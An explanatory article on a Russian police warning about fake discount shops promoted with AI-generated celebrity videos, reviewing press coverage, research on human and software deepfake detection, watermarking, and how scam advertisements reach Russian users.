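# The Russian Interior Ministry's October 2026 warning about fake shops and AI-generated celebrity videos

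## The warning of 27 October 2026

On 27 October 2026, the cybercrime directorate of Russia's Interior Ministry warned the public about fake online shops that offer goods at steep discounts, take full payment in advance and deliver nothing. The directorate added that advertisements for these shops may contain AI-generated videos of well-known people. Russian news sites reported the warning the same day and mentioned the celebrities in their headlines.

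A fake shop in this sense is a website or social media page that takes orders and money for goods its operators never intend to deliver. It differs from a phishing site, which imitates a real company to steal card details, passwords or money. A fake shop's customers choose to pay for what looks like an ordinary purchase.

The October warning came from the central directorate, whose official name is roughly the Directorate for Organising the Fight against the Unlawful Use of Information and Communication Technologies. Russians commonly call it the cyberpolice, and it uses that name for its public channels on Telegram and on MAX, a Russian state-backed messenger. Regional police units use the name too. In February 2026, for instance, www1.ru's *Scammers started promising "cashback" for purchases on marketplaces* (2026) reported a warning from the cyberpolice of St Petersburg and the surrounding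 Leningrad Region about messages that promised 15% cashback and led to phishing sites.

At 08:24 Moscow time, the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru published a short report, *МВД* (Bobyleva, 2026), which cited the MAX channel. Fourteen minutes later, the state news agency RIA Novosti published a fuller account, *МВД предупредило о схеме мошенников с использованием ИИ* (2026), which linked to post 5891 on the Telegram channel. The two accounts agree so closely that the directorate evidently posted the same text on both channels.

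### The scheme and the advice

The fake shop offers electronics, appliances and other goods at a considerable discount, which its operators attribute to "delivery from abroad" or a big sale. They ask for full prepayment and promise delivery within a month. The orders do not arrive on the promised date, supposedly because they "get stuck at customs", and the sellers do not return the money.

Bobyleva quotes the ministry directly from the prepayment onwards. In that passage, the ministry put the words about customs in inverted commas, which RIA Novosti replaced with "supposedly". Either way, the ministry treated the customs story as an excuse. Neither version makes clear whether the sellers offer this excuse unprompted or only when the buyer complains.

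*Tekhnika* is awkward to translate because in a shop it covers both consumer electronics and household appliances, from phones to washing machines. Press accounts of the warning use no more specific term, and they mention no brands, models or figure for the discount.

The message mentions AI in one sentence, which both reports place after the description of the shop. The ministry wrote that, to be convincing, advertisements "may use videos featuring well-known people" generated with AI. The Russian is slightly imprecise because "generated" grammatically modifies "people", not "videos". The sentence could therefore describe a fully synthetic clip or real footage with an altered face or altered speech.

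Both would be deepfakes. A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. The sentences that the press quoted on 27 October do not contain the word, but other ministry statements do. In Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *МВД* (2026), which reports a ministry warning of 23 November, the word is defined in a similar way, as fake video and audio recordings created with AI. In September the ministry's press service used it more broadly. According to RIA Novosti's *В МВД рассказали, как мошенники используют ИИ* (2026), it also applied "deepfakes" to the invented photographs and avatars that fraudsters hide behind when they write to strangers. Such a picture need not show a real person, so it falls outside the narrower definition.

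The ministry closed with three pieces of advice for buyers, which RIA Novosti gives as follows:

- Study reviews on independent platforms.
- Avoid full prepayment. Pay on receipt, or through a service with payment protection (an intermediary that holds the money back from the seller until the buyer confirms that the goods have come).
- Ignore pressure and haste. Phrases such as "only today", "two items left" and "the promotion ends in an hour" are manipulation.

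None of the three is about the video. The fraud as the ministry described it would work without one, because a buyer who found the shop through a text advertisement would pay the same amount and also wait a month.

### "May use" and "use"

According to the quoted sentence, advertisers *may* use such videos. The Russian verb, *mogut*, is about as vague as the English one. It can mean that fraudsters sometimes do this, or only that they could. The wording therefore doesn't show whether the writer had evidence of faked advertisements or only thought them likely.

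Much of the press made the warning sound more certain than it was. RIA Novosti kept "may" in its opening sentence and in the quotation, but its headline states that fraudsters use AI images of celebrities to deceive shoppers. So does the automatic summary above the article, labelled "RIA AI". An hour later the business agency Prime, part of the same state media group, ran almost the same text under the headline *МВД рассказало, как мошенники используют образы звезд для обмана* (2026), again keeping "may" in the article but not in the headline.

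The business daily Kommersant made stronger claims. *В МВД предупредили о мошенничестве с помощью ИИ-роликов со знаменитостями* (2026) begins by reporting that a new fraud scheme using AI has appeared in Russia, and it says fraudsters "use" celebrity videos, without the qualifier "may". It attributes the details of the scheme to the directorate's press service but gives no source for the word "new", which appears neither in the ministry's quoted sentences nor in the accounts by RIA Novosti and Vesti.ru. The summary of *МВД предупредило об обмане в ИИ-роликах со знаменитостями* (2026), from the business daily Vedomosti, also omits the qualifier and adds still images to the videos.

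Other changes are smaller. RT's *В МВД предупредили о мошенничестве с использованием образов знаменитостей* (2026), from the Russian-language service of the state broadcaster, keeps "may" but alters the ending: the fraudsters put off the refund on the pretext of a customs delay, where the ministry had simply written that the money does not come back. (RT illustrated the story with a picture that it labels as AI-generated.)

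INFOX.ru's *МВД* (2026) is the loosest version. It gives the directorate a slightly different name, replaces *tekhnika* with "electronics", and changes the missed date from the day of delivery to the day of dispatch. It also puts a reworded version of the ministry's sentence about AI in quotation marks. It then gives nine tips, on such things as web addresses, tracking numbers and badly synchronised lips, followed by one more recommendation that it attributes to the ministry. Two of the tips partly repeat the ministry's own advice to read reviews on outside sites and to pay on receipt or through a reliable intermediary. The rest do not appear in RIA Novosti, Kommersant or RT. Any advice on spotting deepfakes that is attributed to this warning therefore probably comes from INFOX.ru.

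All these reports are based on one short message, so their number doesn't make its claims more credible. None of them names a celebrity whose face the fraudsters used, a shop, or a platform that carried the advertisements. They also don't give the number of victims or the amount lost, or mention an arrest or a criminal case.

The original post probably did not name any celebrities. RIA Novosti, Kommersant and RT all link to it, but none of them gives a name. A famous name would have made a better headline than "celebrities", so three newsrooms are unlikely to have left one out independently. Their silence is weaker evidence about, say, an example picture attached to the post, which a reporter might not bother to mention.

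The warning is evidence that Russia's cybercrime police regard the fake shop with its customs excuse as a current fraud and consider celebrity deepfakes a plausible way to advertise it. The published text does not establish that a deepfake led to any specific purchase.

### The ministry's other warnings of 2026

The ministry routinely issues warnings like this one. The related headlines under Bobyleva's report include ministry warnings of 7, 18 and 28 September and of 4, 8 and 9 October, on subjects from fake websites to "advantageous financial products". Another warning, about fraudsters who offer virtual foreign bank cards, appeared at 05:28 on 27 October, three hours before the one about celebrities.

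Several of the year's warnings concern fraudsters who impersonate well-known people. On 17 June the weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported what it called a new wave of fraud in the names of well-known bloggers (*МВД предупредило о новой волне мошенничества от имени известных блогеров*, 2026). According to RT's *В МВД рассказали о схемах обмана подписчиков известных блогеров* (2026), the fraudsters break into a known person's page or build a copy of it, then invite followers to put money into a project, join a "closed group" or buy tokens. They back the offer with false reviews, forged screenshots of payouts and videos that fake endorsements from well-known people. In a second version, they tell followers they have won a prize, such as a smartphone or concert tickets, and must first pay a delivery charge, commission or tax.

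A week later, the ministry said more than 150,000 online services generate deepfakes, according to Moskva 24's *В МВД сообщили о существовании в интернете более 150 тыс сервисов* (2026).

By the autumn the ministry was describing fakes of people the victim knows. On 10 September its press service, answering a question from RIA Novosti, described generated video messages that appear to come from family members, managers and colleagues. It said fraudsters use them to speed up the first stage of an attack, when they make contact and need to win trust. On 14 October RIA Novosti reported the ministry's account of how fraudsters can use AI to deceive relatives. RT mentions another ministry statement from before 27 October, which said fraudsters could fake schoolteachers' voices to deceive pupils' parents.

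The October advertisement uses a faked version of a famous actor to recommend a shop to everyone who sees the clip. Hardly any of these viewers can ask the actor about it, whereas a person who gets a request from a faked son or manager can call the real one back.

Four days later, on 31 October, the ministry listed the distinguishing signs of fake shops. Vesti.ru's *В МВД назвали отличительные признаки мошеннических интернет-магазинов* (2026), citing RIA Novosti, gives them as prices well below the market, talk of a "limited batch", a feedback form in place of contact details, and no choice between courier and collection. In this warning, the sellers demand prepayment for transport and send fictitious payment documents. The article mentions AI only in a reminder of the earlier warning.

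On 23 November, the same directorate wrote on MAX about accounts that impersonate well-known people and heads of state bodies. Their operators copy names and photographs from real profiles, promote fictitious investments and try to obtain personal data. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reports that they may also use deepfakes to make the imitation more convincing. This time the advice does address the impersonation. The directorate recommends checking the account and the offer through the person's official channels and not making any financial decision based on a post, even if the account does belong to somebody famous.

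### Was the scheme new?

Most parts of the warning were not new. The low prices, time pressure and prepayment all appear in a Belarusian notice to shoppers from July 2026, *Бдительность при покупках в интернете* (2026). It describes sellers on social media who offer furniture, electronics or clothing far below the market price and claim that time is short and demand is high. The buyer pays part or all of the price in advance and receives nothing. The notice does not mention AI, and it describes this kind of deception as *still* among the most widespread crimes, so the method was already old by that summer. Russian experts outside the ministry also described such shops before 27 October, in RT's *Доцент Щербаченко* (2026) on 29 September and in Argumenty i Fakty's *Киберэксперт Вураско назвал признаки мошеннических интернет-магазинов* (2026) on 14 October.

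The customs story was in circulation by August at the latest. *«Посылка на таможне»* (Krachun, 2026) reports on messages about a parcel held at customs whose recipient must urgently pay the duty. In those messages, fraudsters use the story to get a payment, whereas in the October scheme they already have the money and use it to explain why the goods have not arrived. In the same month, the Kaliningrad news site Klops.ru published *Мошенники придумали новую схему обмана россиян по предоплате за страховку* (2026), on a scheme involving prepayment for insurance, customs and logistics, which the headline also described as new.

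The videos in the June warning already imitated celebrity endorsements. They only partly match those in the October warning, because they promoted investments instead of household goods and RT does not say how the fraudsters made them.

None of these earlier accounts combines a celebrity deepfake with a discount shop, full prepayment, a month's wait and a customs excuse. Kommersant's word "new" could fit that combination if fraudsters first used it in October. But the ministry's quoted text contains no such claim and no date for the first case, and a scheme can run for a long time before the police describe it. It is safer to conclude that the directorate described a familiar prepayment fraud promoted with a kind of advertising that its colleagues had been warning about, in other settings, since at least June.

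On 21 November, Lenta.ru's *Россиян предупредили о новой схеме мошенничества с участием знаменитостей* (2026) again called the scheme new, reporting that fraudsters had *begun* to use AI for fake advertisements in which actors, singers and bloggers offer goods at huge discounts or promise high returns on investments. Its source was Petr Shcherbachenko, an associate professor at the Financial University in Moscow, who had also supplied the August story about customs and the September one about fictitious shops. Two days later, the directorate's own message about impersonators, as quoted by Parlamentskaya Gazeta, began "Fraudsters continue to use fake accounts".

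## How a celebrity's face and voice are faked, and how well fakes are recognised

The ministry's word "generated" fits several ways of making a celebrity video. Fraudsters can add new lip movements to real footage, put the celebrity's face over an actor's, or generate the whole scene from a written description and reference pictures. Most of these clips also need a cloned voice, because no recording exists of the celebrity recommending the shop.

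All the techniques use neural networks that have learned how faces move or voices sound from large collections of recordings. Many older video systems train two networks against each other, one to generate faces and the other to tell them from real ones. Newer systems are often diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until the result resembles the training footage. According to Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, the older method tends to leave characteristic traces that a detector can learn, while diffusion produces pictures that are statistically closer to real footage and have fewer of these traces.

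### From source material to finished clip

Lip synchronisation combines real footage of the celebrity, such as a television interview, with a new soundtrack. The model redraws the mouth frame by frame to fit the new words and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, used a tool of this kind that needs minutes of video of the particular person talking. It typically distorts the inside of the mouth and leaves the lips slightly out of time with the sound. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) proposes detecting such fakes by a subtler fault, a mismatch between the lips and the pose of the head, which still moves as it did with the original words.

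In face swapping, another person performs the script on camera, and a model draws the celebrity's face over the performer's, keeping the performer's expressions and head movements. One photograph of the celebrity can be enough. Pasternak and colleagues made their swaps with InSwapper, a model also used in Haotian AI, which its sellers market for fraud. Faults tend to appear where the new face meets the performer's head, or as flicker between frames. The hair, hands and build remain the performer's, as does the voice unless the operator changes it too.

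Voice cloning comes in two forms. In text-to-speech, the operator supplies a script and a sample of the celebrity's voice, and the model generates the speech in that voice. In voice conversion, another person speaks the lines and the model changes the sound of the voice but keeps the words and timing. The sample can be short. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) cloned 220 speakers from two recordings each, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. In experiments from 2023, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026) trained a different kind of model on about 14 minutes of speech. Cloned speech can still contain audible glitches or unnatural intonation.

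A text-to-video model generates every frame from a written description, so the operator needs no footage. Google's Veo 3 also generates background sound and dialogue with matching lip movements, according to *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025). To show a particular person, the operator adds reference images. Some models animate a single portrait, guided by an audio track or by another person's filmed performance. Others replace the person in an existing video with the one in a photograph.

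Generated scenes may contain extra limbs, unnatural movement or inconsistent lighting. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, note that the worst flaws may be near the edge of the frame, in secondary objects and figures. Many detectors, as Pasternak and colleagues point out, look for traces left by altering a real recording, such as a clash between a changed picture and untouched sound. A fully generated clip has no such traces because it isn't made from a real recording.

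Commercial voice-cloning services may require proof that a customer owns the voice, and they can log and block requests. Software running on the fraudster's own computer has none of these controls.

### Why celebrities, and why a phone hides the faults

These techniques need anything from one photograph to several minutes of clear speech to camera. Few private people have published that much footage of themselves, but a well-known actor has hours of well-lit interviews with clean sound. A fraudster can pick the passage that suits the software best, with the face towards the camera and nothing in front of it. Researchers also use celebrity footage. Celeb-DF, a standard research collection described in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), contains 5,639 fakes made from 590 celebrity videos.

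A convincing fake does not require expensive equipment. *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (Rikard-Bell, 2026) reports that researchers at Utah Valley University fooled most of their test subjects with fakes made with public tools on an old student-owned laptop.

An advertisement on a phone is small, short and heavily compressed, all of which make a fake harder to recognise. Compression discards fine detail, including many traces of AI generation. Hasan and colleagues showed 271 people silent five-second clips in high and low resolution. People separated fake from real better in high resolution, with an AUC more than eight points higher. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. Advertisements are usually short and scripted, and Barrington and colleagues found that listeners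 judged longer and unscripted voice recordings more accurately.

Compression also degrades genuine advertisements, so a blurred mouth on a phone is weak evidence that a video is fake. But poor quality still makes a fraudster's video less convincing. In online experiments by Wegmann and colleagues, each with more than 300 Americans, visual distortions and deepfake faults both lowered the credibility of an educational video.

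### How well people recognise fakes

On average, people distinguish deepfakes from real media little better than by guessing. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of research up to October 2024, pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants and puts overall accuracy at 55.5%, with an uncertainty interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. Accuracy for video is 57.3% (47.8% to 66.6%). Both intervals include 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Participants had only a 39% chance of recognising a deepfake, which implies that they leaned towards calling things real. For still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pools 36 studies with 13,197 participants and finds an accuracy of 56.1%, slightly but reliably above chance.

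Much of that evidence predates current generators. Results from newer experiments vary widely, partly because they used different kinds of video. Pasternak and colleagues used clips of politicians and newscasters talking to camera. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) also used people talking, but from two older research collections. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, while Sarfraz and colleagues used film scenes, historical footage and landscapes. Liu and colleagues included crime and war footage and degraded every clip to imitate repeated reposting. In each experiment, viewers labelled clips as real or fake, and about half the clips were fake.

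| Experiment | Viewers | Clips per viewer | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasternak and colleagues | 31 hearing adults, in person | 30, with sound | 88.0% | In line with accuracy |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 110 adults online | 40 from each collection, with sound | 63.3% and 59.5% | About 12 points above accuracy |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 US adults online | 18, silent | 62.5% | 64% certain on average |
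| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 adults online | 36, silent | 60% | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | 212 students and 13 AI specialists | 22, degraded | 54.7% | Not measured |

The 88% in the first experiment is an outlier, and the test conditions help to explain it. Those viewers sat with a researcher, could replay each clip and had to give reasons for their answers. The face filled the frame, and the fakes were made with tools available in early 2025. Another 49 participants, who were deaf or hard of hearing, scored lower, at 76.4%, mainly because they judged more genuine clips to be fake. In the last experiment in the table, viewers scored almost exactly the 54.5% that a person would have got by calling every clip fake, and the AI specialists did no better than the students. Celebrity advertisements show a talking face with sound, like the clips in the first experiment, but their picture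 quality is closer to that of the clips in the last.

The best fakes are also harder to recognise than these averages suggest. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from text. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similar results for newer commercial systems, with reviewers identifying 45.1% of clips from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. They also mistook genuine footage for generated footage in 22.8% of their judgments. Even when Hasan and colleagues averaged many viewers' ratings of each clip, the combined ratings identified only 47.5% of the fakes from the strongest generators they tested.

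*BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for techniques that alter a real person's video. The researchers recorded 496 consenting volunteers in five languages, none of them Russian, and faked them with 11 video tools and four voice-cloning tools. Fifty-one fluent speakers then rated 1,036 clips. They judged 37% to 50% of the face swaps real or probably real, depending on the tool. For the three lip-sync tools, the rate was 50% to 67% when the soundtrack was a real recording, but only 27% to 41% when it was a cloned voice. Only about 30 rated clips per tool had real sound, but the results suggest that raters often recognised a fake by its cloned voice. That is a disadvantage for fraudsters, who need the celebrity to say something new and so can't rely on a real recording.

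A cloned voice can pass for the real person's. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group of 300, who knew that some voices were artificial, correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Someone watching an advertisement is closer to the first group, because they are judging who is speaking and have not been prompted to ask whether the voice is real.

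Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Hashmi and colleagues found that viewers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, confidence matched accuracy on average, but participants ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high against other people. The more a participant's confidence exceeded their accuracy, the more inclined they were to call videos human-made and to share them. This is only an association and does not show that confidence leads people to share.

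Practice helps a little. Hashmi and colleagues told viewers the right answer after every clip and then showed them the same clips again. Accuracy rose to only about 68% for both collections, and viewers got some clips wrong that they had first judged correctly. Across the older research, training, software support and similar help brought accuracy to about 65%, according to *As good as chance*.

None of these experiments tested Russian shoppers on faked Russian celebrities, and familiarity with a celebrity may help people spot a fake. Barrington and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people recognised fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time, and note that most listeners know such speakers well. A fan might likewise notice that an actor sounds wrong. But participants in these video experiments knew that they were looking for fakes, while somebody scrolling through a feed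 has no such warning. Older buyers may be easier to fool. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes research in which AI-generated faces could look more authentic than photographs of real people, especially to older adults.

### How well software recognises fakes

Detection software can do very well on laboratory collections. Hashmi and colleagues cite detectors that classified 87.5% to 97.5% of their FakeAVCeleb clips correctly, compared with 63.3% for people. Liu and colleagues report scores above 97% on some recent collections of generated video. Detectors usually get such scores on clips from the same collection they were trained on. They may then rely on a quirk of that collection, such as a difference in frame rate between the real and generated videos, that is absent elsewhere. Segna and colleagues saw this effect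 in their tests, where detectors trained on their material scored almost perfectly, while the best of those trained on other data reached an AUC of 79.8%.

Detectors do much worse on fakes from real circulation, such as those in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lose roughly half their AUC on this collection, which leaves even an excellent one close to guessing, and no commercial system reaches 90% accuracy. Some of the shortfall comes from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of a simple image detector and raised its accuracy on the collection to 81%, about level with the leading commercial product at 82%.

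For still images, *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) compares ten detectors on circulating pictures and on eight other test collections. The detectors caught a smaller share of AI-generated images among the circulating pictures, by 21 to 70 percentage points. General-purpose AI models did better than these specialised detectors, partly because they could use knowledge of the pictured event to judge whether a plausible scene was real.

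Liu and colleagues tried to separate the causes of detection failure in video. They assembled 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fake, and passed each through between one and twenty simulated uploads to services such as WhatsApp, TikTok and Instagram. The best of 18 detectors caught 14.1% of the fakes when allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine clips. Newer generators and unfamiliar subjects accounted for part of the failure, lowering one detector's AUC from 74% to 63% before any compression. Compression accounted for the rest, and lowered another detector's AUC from 93% to near 50% within five rounds.

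*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* also simulated sharing on social media. After this, one group of detectors, AI models specially trained to recognise generated video, caught only 1.4% of fakes, down from 46.0%.

The detector proposed in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) still distinguished AI-generated videos from real ones well after strong compression, with an average AUC above 92%. However, the test re-encoded the videos only once and did not use clips from circulation. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that detectors only a few years old were largely obsolete against newer generators. Hany Farid, a leading specialist in digital forensics, said that fakes now evade tools he created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

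Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) found in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* that people outperformed software at spotting deepfakes in poor footage. The two made different mistakes, so combining their judgments worked better than either alone. Free checking sites give shoppers less reliable help. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested six such tools on images in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* and found that professional investigators outperformed them all. The forensic tools caught most fakes but raised many false alarms, while the AI classifiers missed more fakes but raised fewer false alarms.

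### The cost of false alarms

When fakes are rare, most of the advertisements that even a good detector flags can be genuine. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 advertisements contain a deepfake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine advertisements. It would flag 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine advertisements, so only about 2% of its 5,090 flags would be correct.

In general, the proportion of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of advertisements that are fake, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine advertisements it wrongly flags. When *p* is very small, the result depends mostly on *f*. In this example, half the flags would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one genuine advertisement in a thousand. The best detector in the test by Liu and colleagues, set to a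 1% false-alarm rate, would catch 14 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 999 genuine advertisements.

A larger share of the detector's flags would be right if the advertisements were filtered first. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 advertisements show a celebrity, and all 100 fakes are among them. Applied only to those 2,000, the original detector would find 95 fakes and raise 95 false alarms, so half its flags would be right. Some platforms match faces in advertisements against those of celebrities, which can serve as this kind of filter.

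A buyer who distrusts a genuine advertisement loses a bargain at most, but a platform that acted on all 4,995 false alarms would block thousands of honest advertisers. Shoppers can therefore reject an advertisement on much weaker evidence than a platform should use to block it automatically.

### Provenance marks and watermarks

A viewer or platform can check where a video came from instead of looking for faults. A provenance record is a digitally signed statement attached to the file that lists the device or program that made it and any later edits. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity; the reference list of *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) dates version 2.4 to April 2026. A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. It can be a visible label in the corner or an invisible pattern that only suitable software can read, such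 as SynthID, which Google embeds in clips from Veo 3.

A provenance record is easy to lose because it is stored in the file's metadata, separately from the picture. Screen recording doesn't copy it, and any upload or conversion that strips the metadata removes it. Liu and colleagues removed all metadata from their 10,000 videos as a routine step. Visible labels are no harder to remove. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) cropped them out of its Veo 3.1 clips. Invisible watermarks can better survive ordinary cropping and compression, though heavy editing may damage them too.

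Fraudsters can also avoid marks by running lip-sync and face-swap programs on a private computer, since these programs need not add any. Someone already committing fraud is unlikely to follow a labelling rule. A missing mark therefore proves little, especially since many genuine advertisements carry none either. Pasternak and colleagues note that provenance standards depend on wide adoption at every stage from camera to screen. An intact mark can still be decisive. If a supposed interview with an actor carries Google's watermark, a Google model generated or altered at least part of it.

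### Why blinking, hands and lip timing no longer suffice

Checking the eyes, hands and lips, as viewers are still advised to do, misses many deepfakes, partly because some techniques reuse a real person's movements. In a lip-synced clip, the eyes and hands look normal because they come from real footage of the celebrity. In a face swap, the hands belong to a real performer, and the blinking generally follows the performer's. Only a generated scene or an animated portrait requires the model to invent eye and hand movements, and newer models do this much better than older ones.

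Lip timing is a better test, since lip-syncing changes the mouth. But the operator can make several versions and publish the best. Pasternak and colleagues likewise generated more than 1,000 candidate clips for their experiment and threw out those with visible seams, flicker, distorted mouths or lips out of time with the sound. Even under good viewing conditions, their participants missed nearly one in five of the remaining lip-synced fakes. A buyer who sees lips out of time with the sound has good reason to be suspicious, although dubbing or a poor connection can produce the same effect in a genuine video.

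## How the advertisements reach buyers

Fraudsters can pay an advertising platform to show a celebrity clip in strangers' feeds, or pay a blogger or channel owner to post it. They can also publish it from their own account and rely on the platform's recommendations to spread it. The ministry named no platform or route in October, so any of these is possible.

### From account to viewer

To buy space on a platform, an advertiser opens an account, adds a payment method, uploads the clip with a link to the shop and sets a budget. Some platforms ask for proof of identity, often only from certain kinds of advertiser. Software then checks the picture, the text, the linked page and the account's history against the platform's rules, and human reviewers look at some of the doubtful cases. Fraudsters can get past these checks by changing the linked page later or by showing different visitors different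 versions of it.

The software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be fraudulent, and the platform decides how high the estimate must be before it acts. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, banned advertisers only at 95% certainty, according to internal documents that the news agency Reuters obtained and the marketing site PPC Land summarised. Suspected fraudsters below that level could keep advertising but paid higher prices, known as a "penalty bid". A high threshold spares honest advertisers but lets many frauds through. If the estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent are frauds, and all 100 keep their accounts.

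An approved advertisement then competes in an auction each time someone opens the feed. Platforms typically multiply the advertiser's bid per click by the estimated chance that the viewer will click, and adjust the result for quality. They estimate this chance from what the viewer has watched and clicked before, so the fraudster does not need to know who is looking for a cheap phone. Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025), which is based on the same documents, reports that Meta's system showed scam advertisements to the users most likely to click on them.

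Higher advertising prices do little to deter a fake shop. In an invented example, an honest shop earns 2,000 roubles on each phone and makes one sale per 200 clicks, so it can afford to bid up to 10 roubles a click. A fake shop that takes 25,000 roubles for the same phone and sends nothing can afford up to 125 roubles a click at the same rate of sales. If 1% of viewers click on the honest shop's advertisement and 3% click on the fake shop's celebrity video, the honest shop can bid up to 0.10 roubles per view and the fake shop up to 3.75. A penalty would have to reduce the fake shop's bid more than 37-fold before the honest shop could win.

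Scammers whose account is banned can run the same clip and shop from another one, either a throwaway account opened or bought for the purpose or an account stolen from a business or blogger. A stolen account has followers and a clean history, and may have a working payment card attached. Meta said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams and 159 million advertisements in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). These figures don't measure how much Meta missed or how many banned advertisers came back.

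Fraudsters who post clips from their own accounts avoid the advertising review, although the platform can still delete the posts. In *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, the British consumer organisation Which? describes seven such accounts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Their videos showed apparently AI-generated craftspeople telling sad stories about unsold handmade goods, and had hundreds of thousands of views. One account first showed a boy selling cardigans and later a man selling inflatables, and the website for the inflatables also sold the boy's cardigans. A boy who made mugs and a girl who knitted toys appeared on different accounts that led to the same website, so the site could lose one account and still receive customers through the other.

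Which? reported the accounts to the platforms. TikTok removed those it hosted. YouTube labelled some of the videos as AI-generated, which leaves the videos and their links in place. Meta was still investigating when Which? published its findings. Unlike the Russian case, this one involved invented sellers instead of celebrities, and Which? expected most buyers to receive a poor substitute rather than nothing.

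### Which services carry advertising to people in Russia

Much of the research on scam advertising concerns Meta, but in March 2022 both Meta and Google stopped selling advertisements aimed at people in Russia. Advertising on Instagram and YouTube therefore reaches Russians mainly through bloggers' own posts. Russians who get round the blocks on these sites with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country, may also see advertisements meant for that country.

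Since 1 September 2025, Russian law has also prohibited advertising on the online resources of organisations that Russia has declared "undesirable" or banned as extremist or terrorist, and on any resource to which the authorities have restricted access (law firm Marillion, *On the prohibition of advertising on Telegram and YouTube*, 2026). Instagram and Facebook clearly fall under the ban, because Russia blocked both in 2022 and designates Meta as extremist. The ban threatened some bloggers' livelihoods. One content creator with more than 30,000 subscribers told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) that Instagram was still her main source of income, and that advertisers paid "pennies" for her Telegram channel in comparison.

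It was less clear whether businesses could legally advertise on Telegram and YouTube. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, had slowed both services but not added them to its register of blocked resources. It still notified owners who registered channels with more than 10,000 subscribers that they could place advertisements. In February 2026, however, the Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS), which enforces the advertising law, opened cases over an advertisement for a fitness platform on Telegram and one for energy bars on YouTube. The Moscow Times' *Federal Anti-Monopoly Service Grants Grace Period* (2026) calls these criminal charges, but Marillion lists administrative penalties of 100,000 to 500,000 roubles for a company and 4,000 to 20,000 for a responsible official.

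After protests from bloggers and members of parliament, the FAS announced on 25 March that it would not penalise advertising on Telegram and YouTube until the end of 2026. It still regarded such advertising as a breach of the law. Interfax's *Liability for advertising on Telegram, YouTube will not be applied* (2026) adds that both the advertiser and whoever distributes the advertisement are liable, and that enforcement on Instagram and Facebook would continue. In early December 2026, advertisers therefore face this situation:

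| Service | Legal position | Main ways to advertise to people in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | Legal | The platform's own system and bloggers' posts |
| MAX | Legal | Posts in channels |
| Telegram | A breach according to the FAS, but no penalties until the end of the year | Telegram's own advertisements and posts in channels |
| YouTube | The same as Telegram | Bloggers' videos |
| Instagram and Facebook | Prohibited, with penalties already in force | Bloggers' posts |

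In April, advertising posts on VKontakte, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok together drew 10.1 billion views, according to *Российские блоги в мессенджерах теряют рекламные бюджеты* (2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. That was 4.6% fewer than in March, mainly because views on Telegram fell by 32%.

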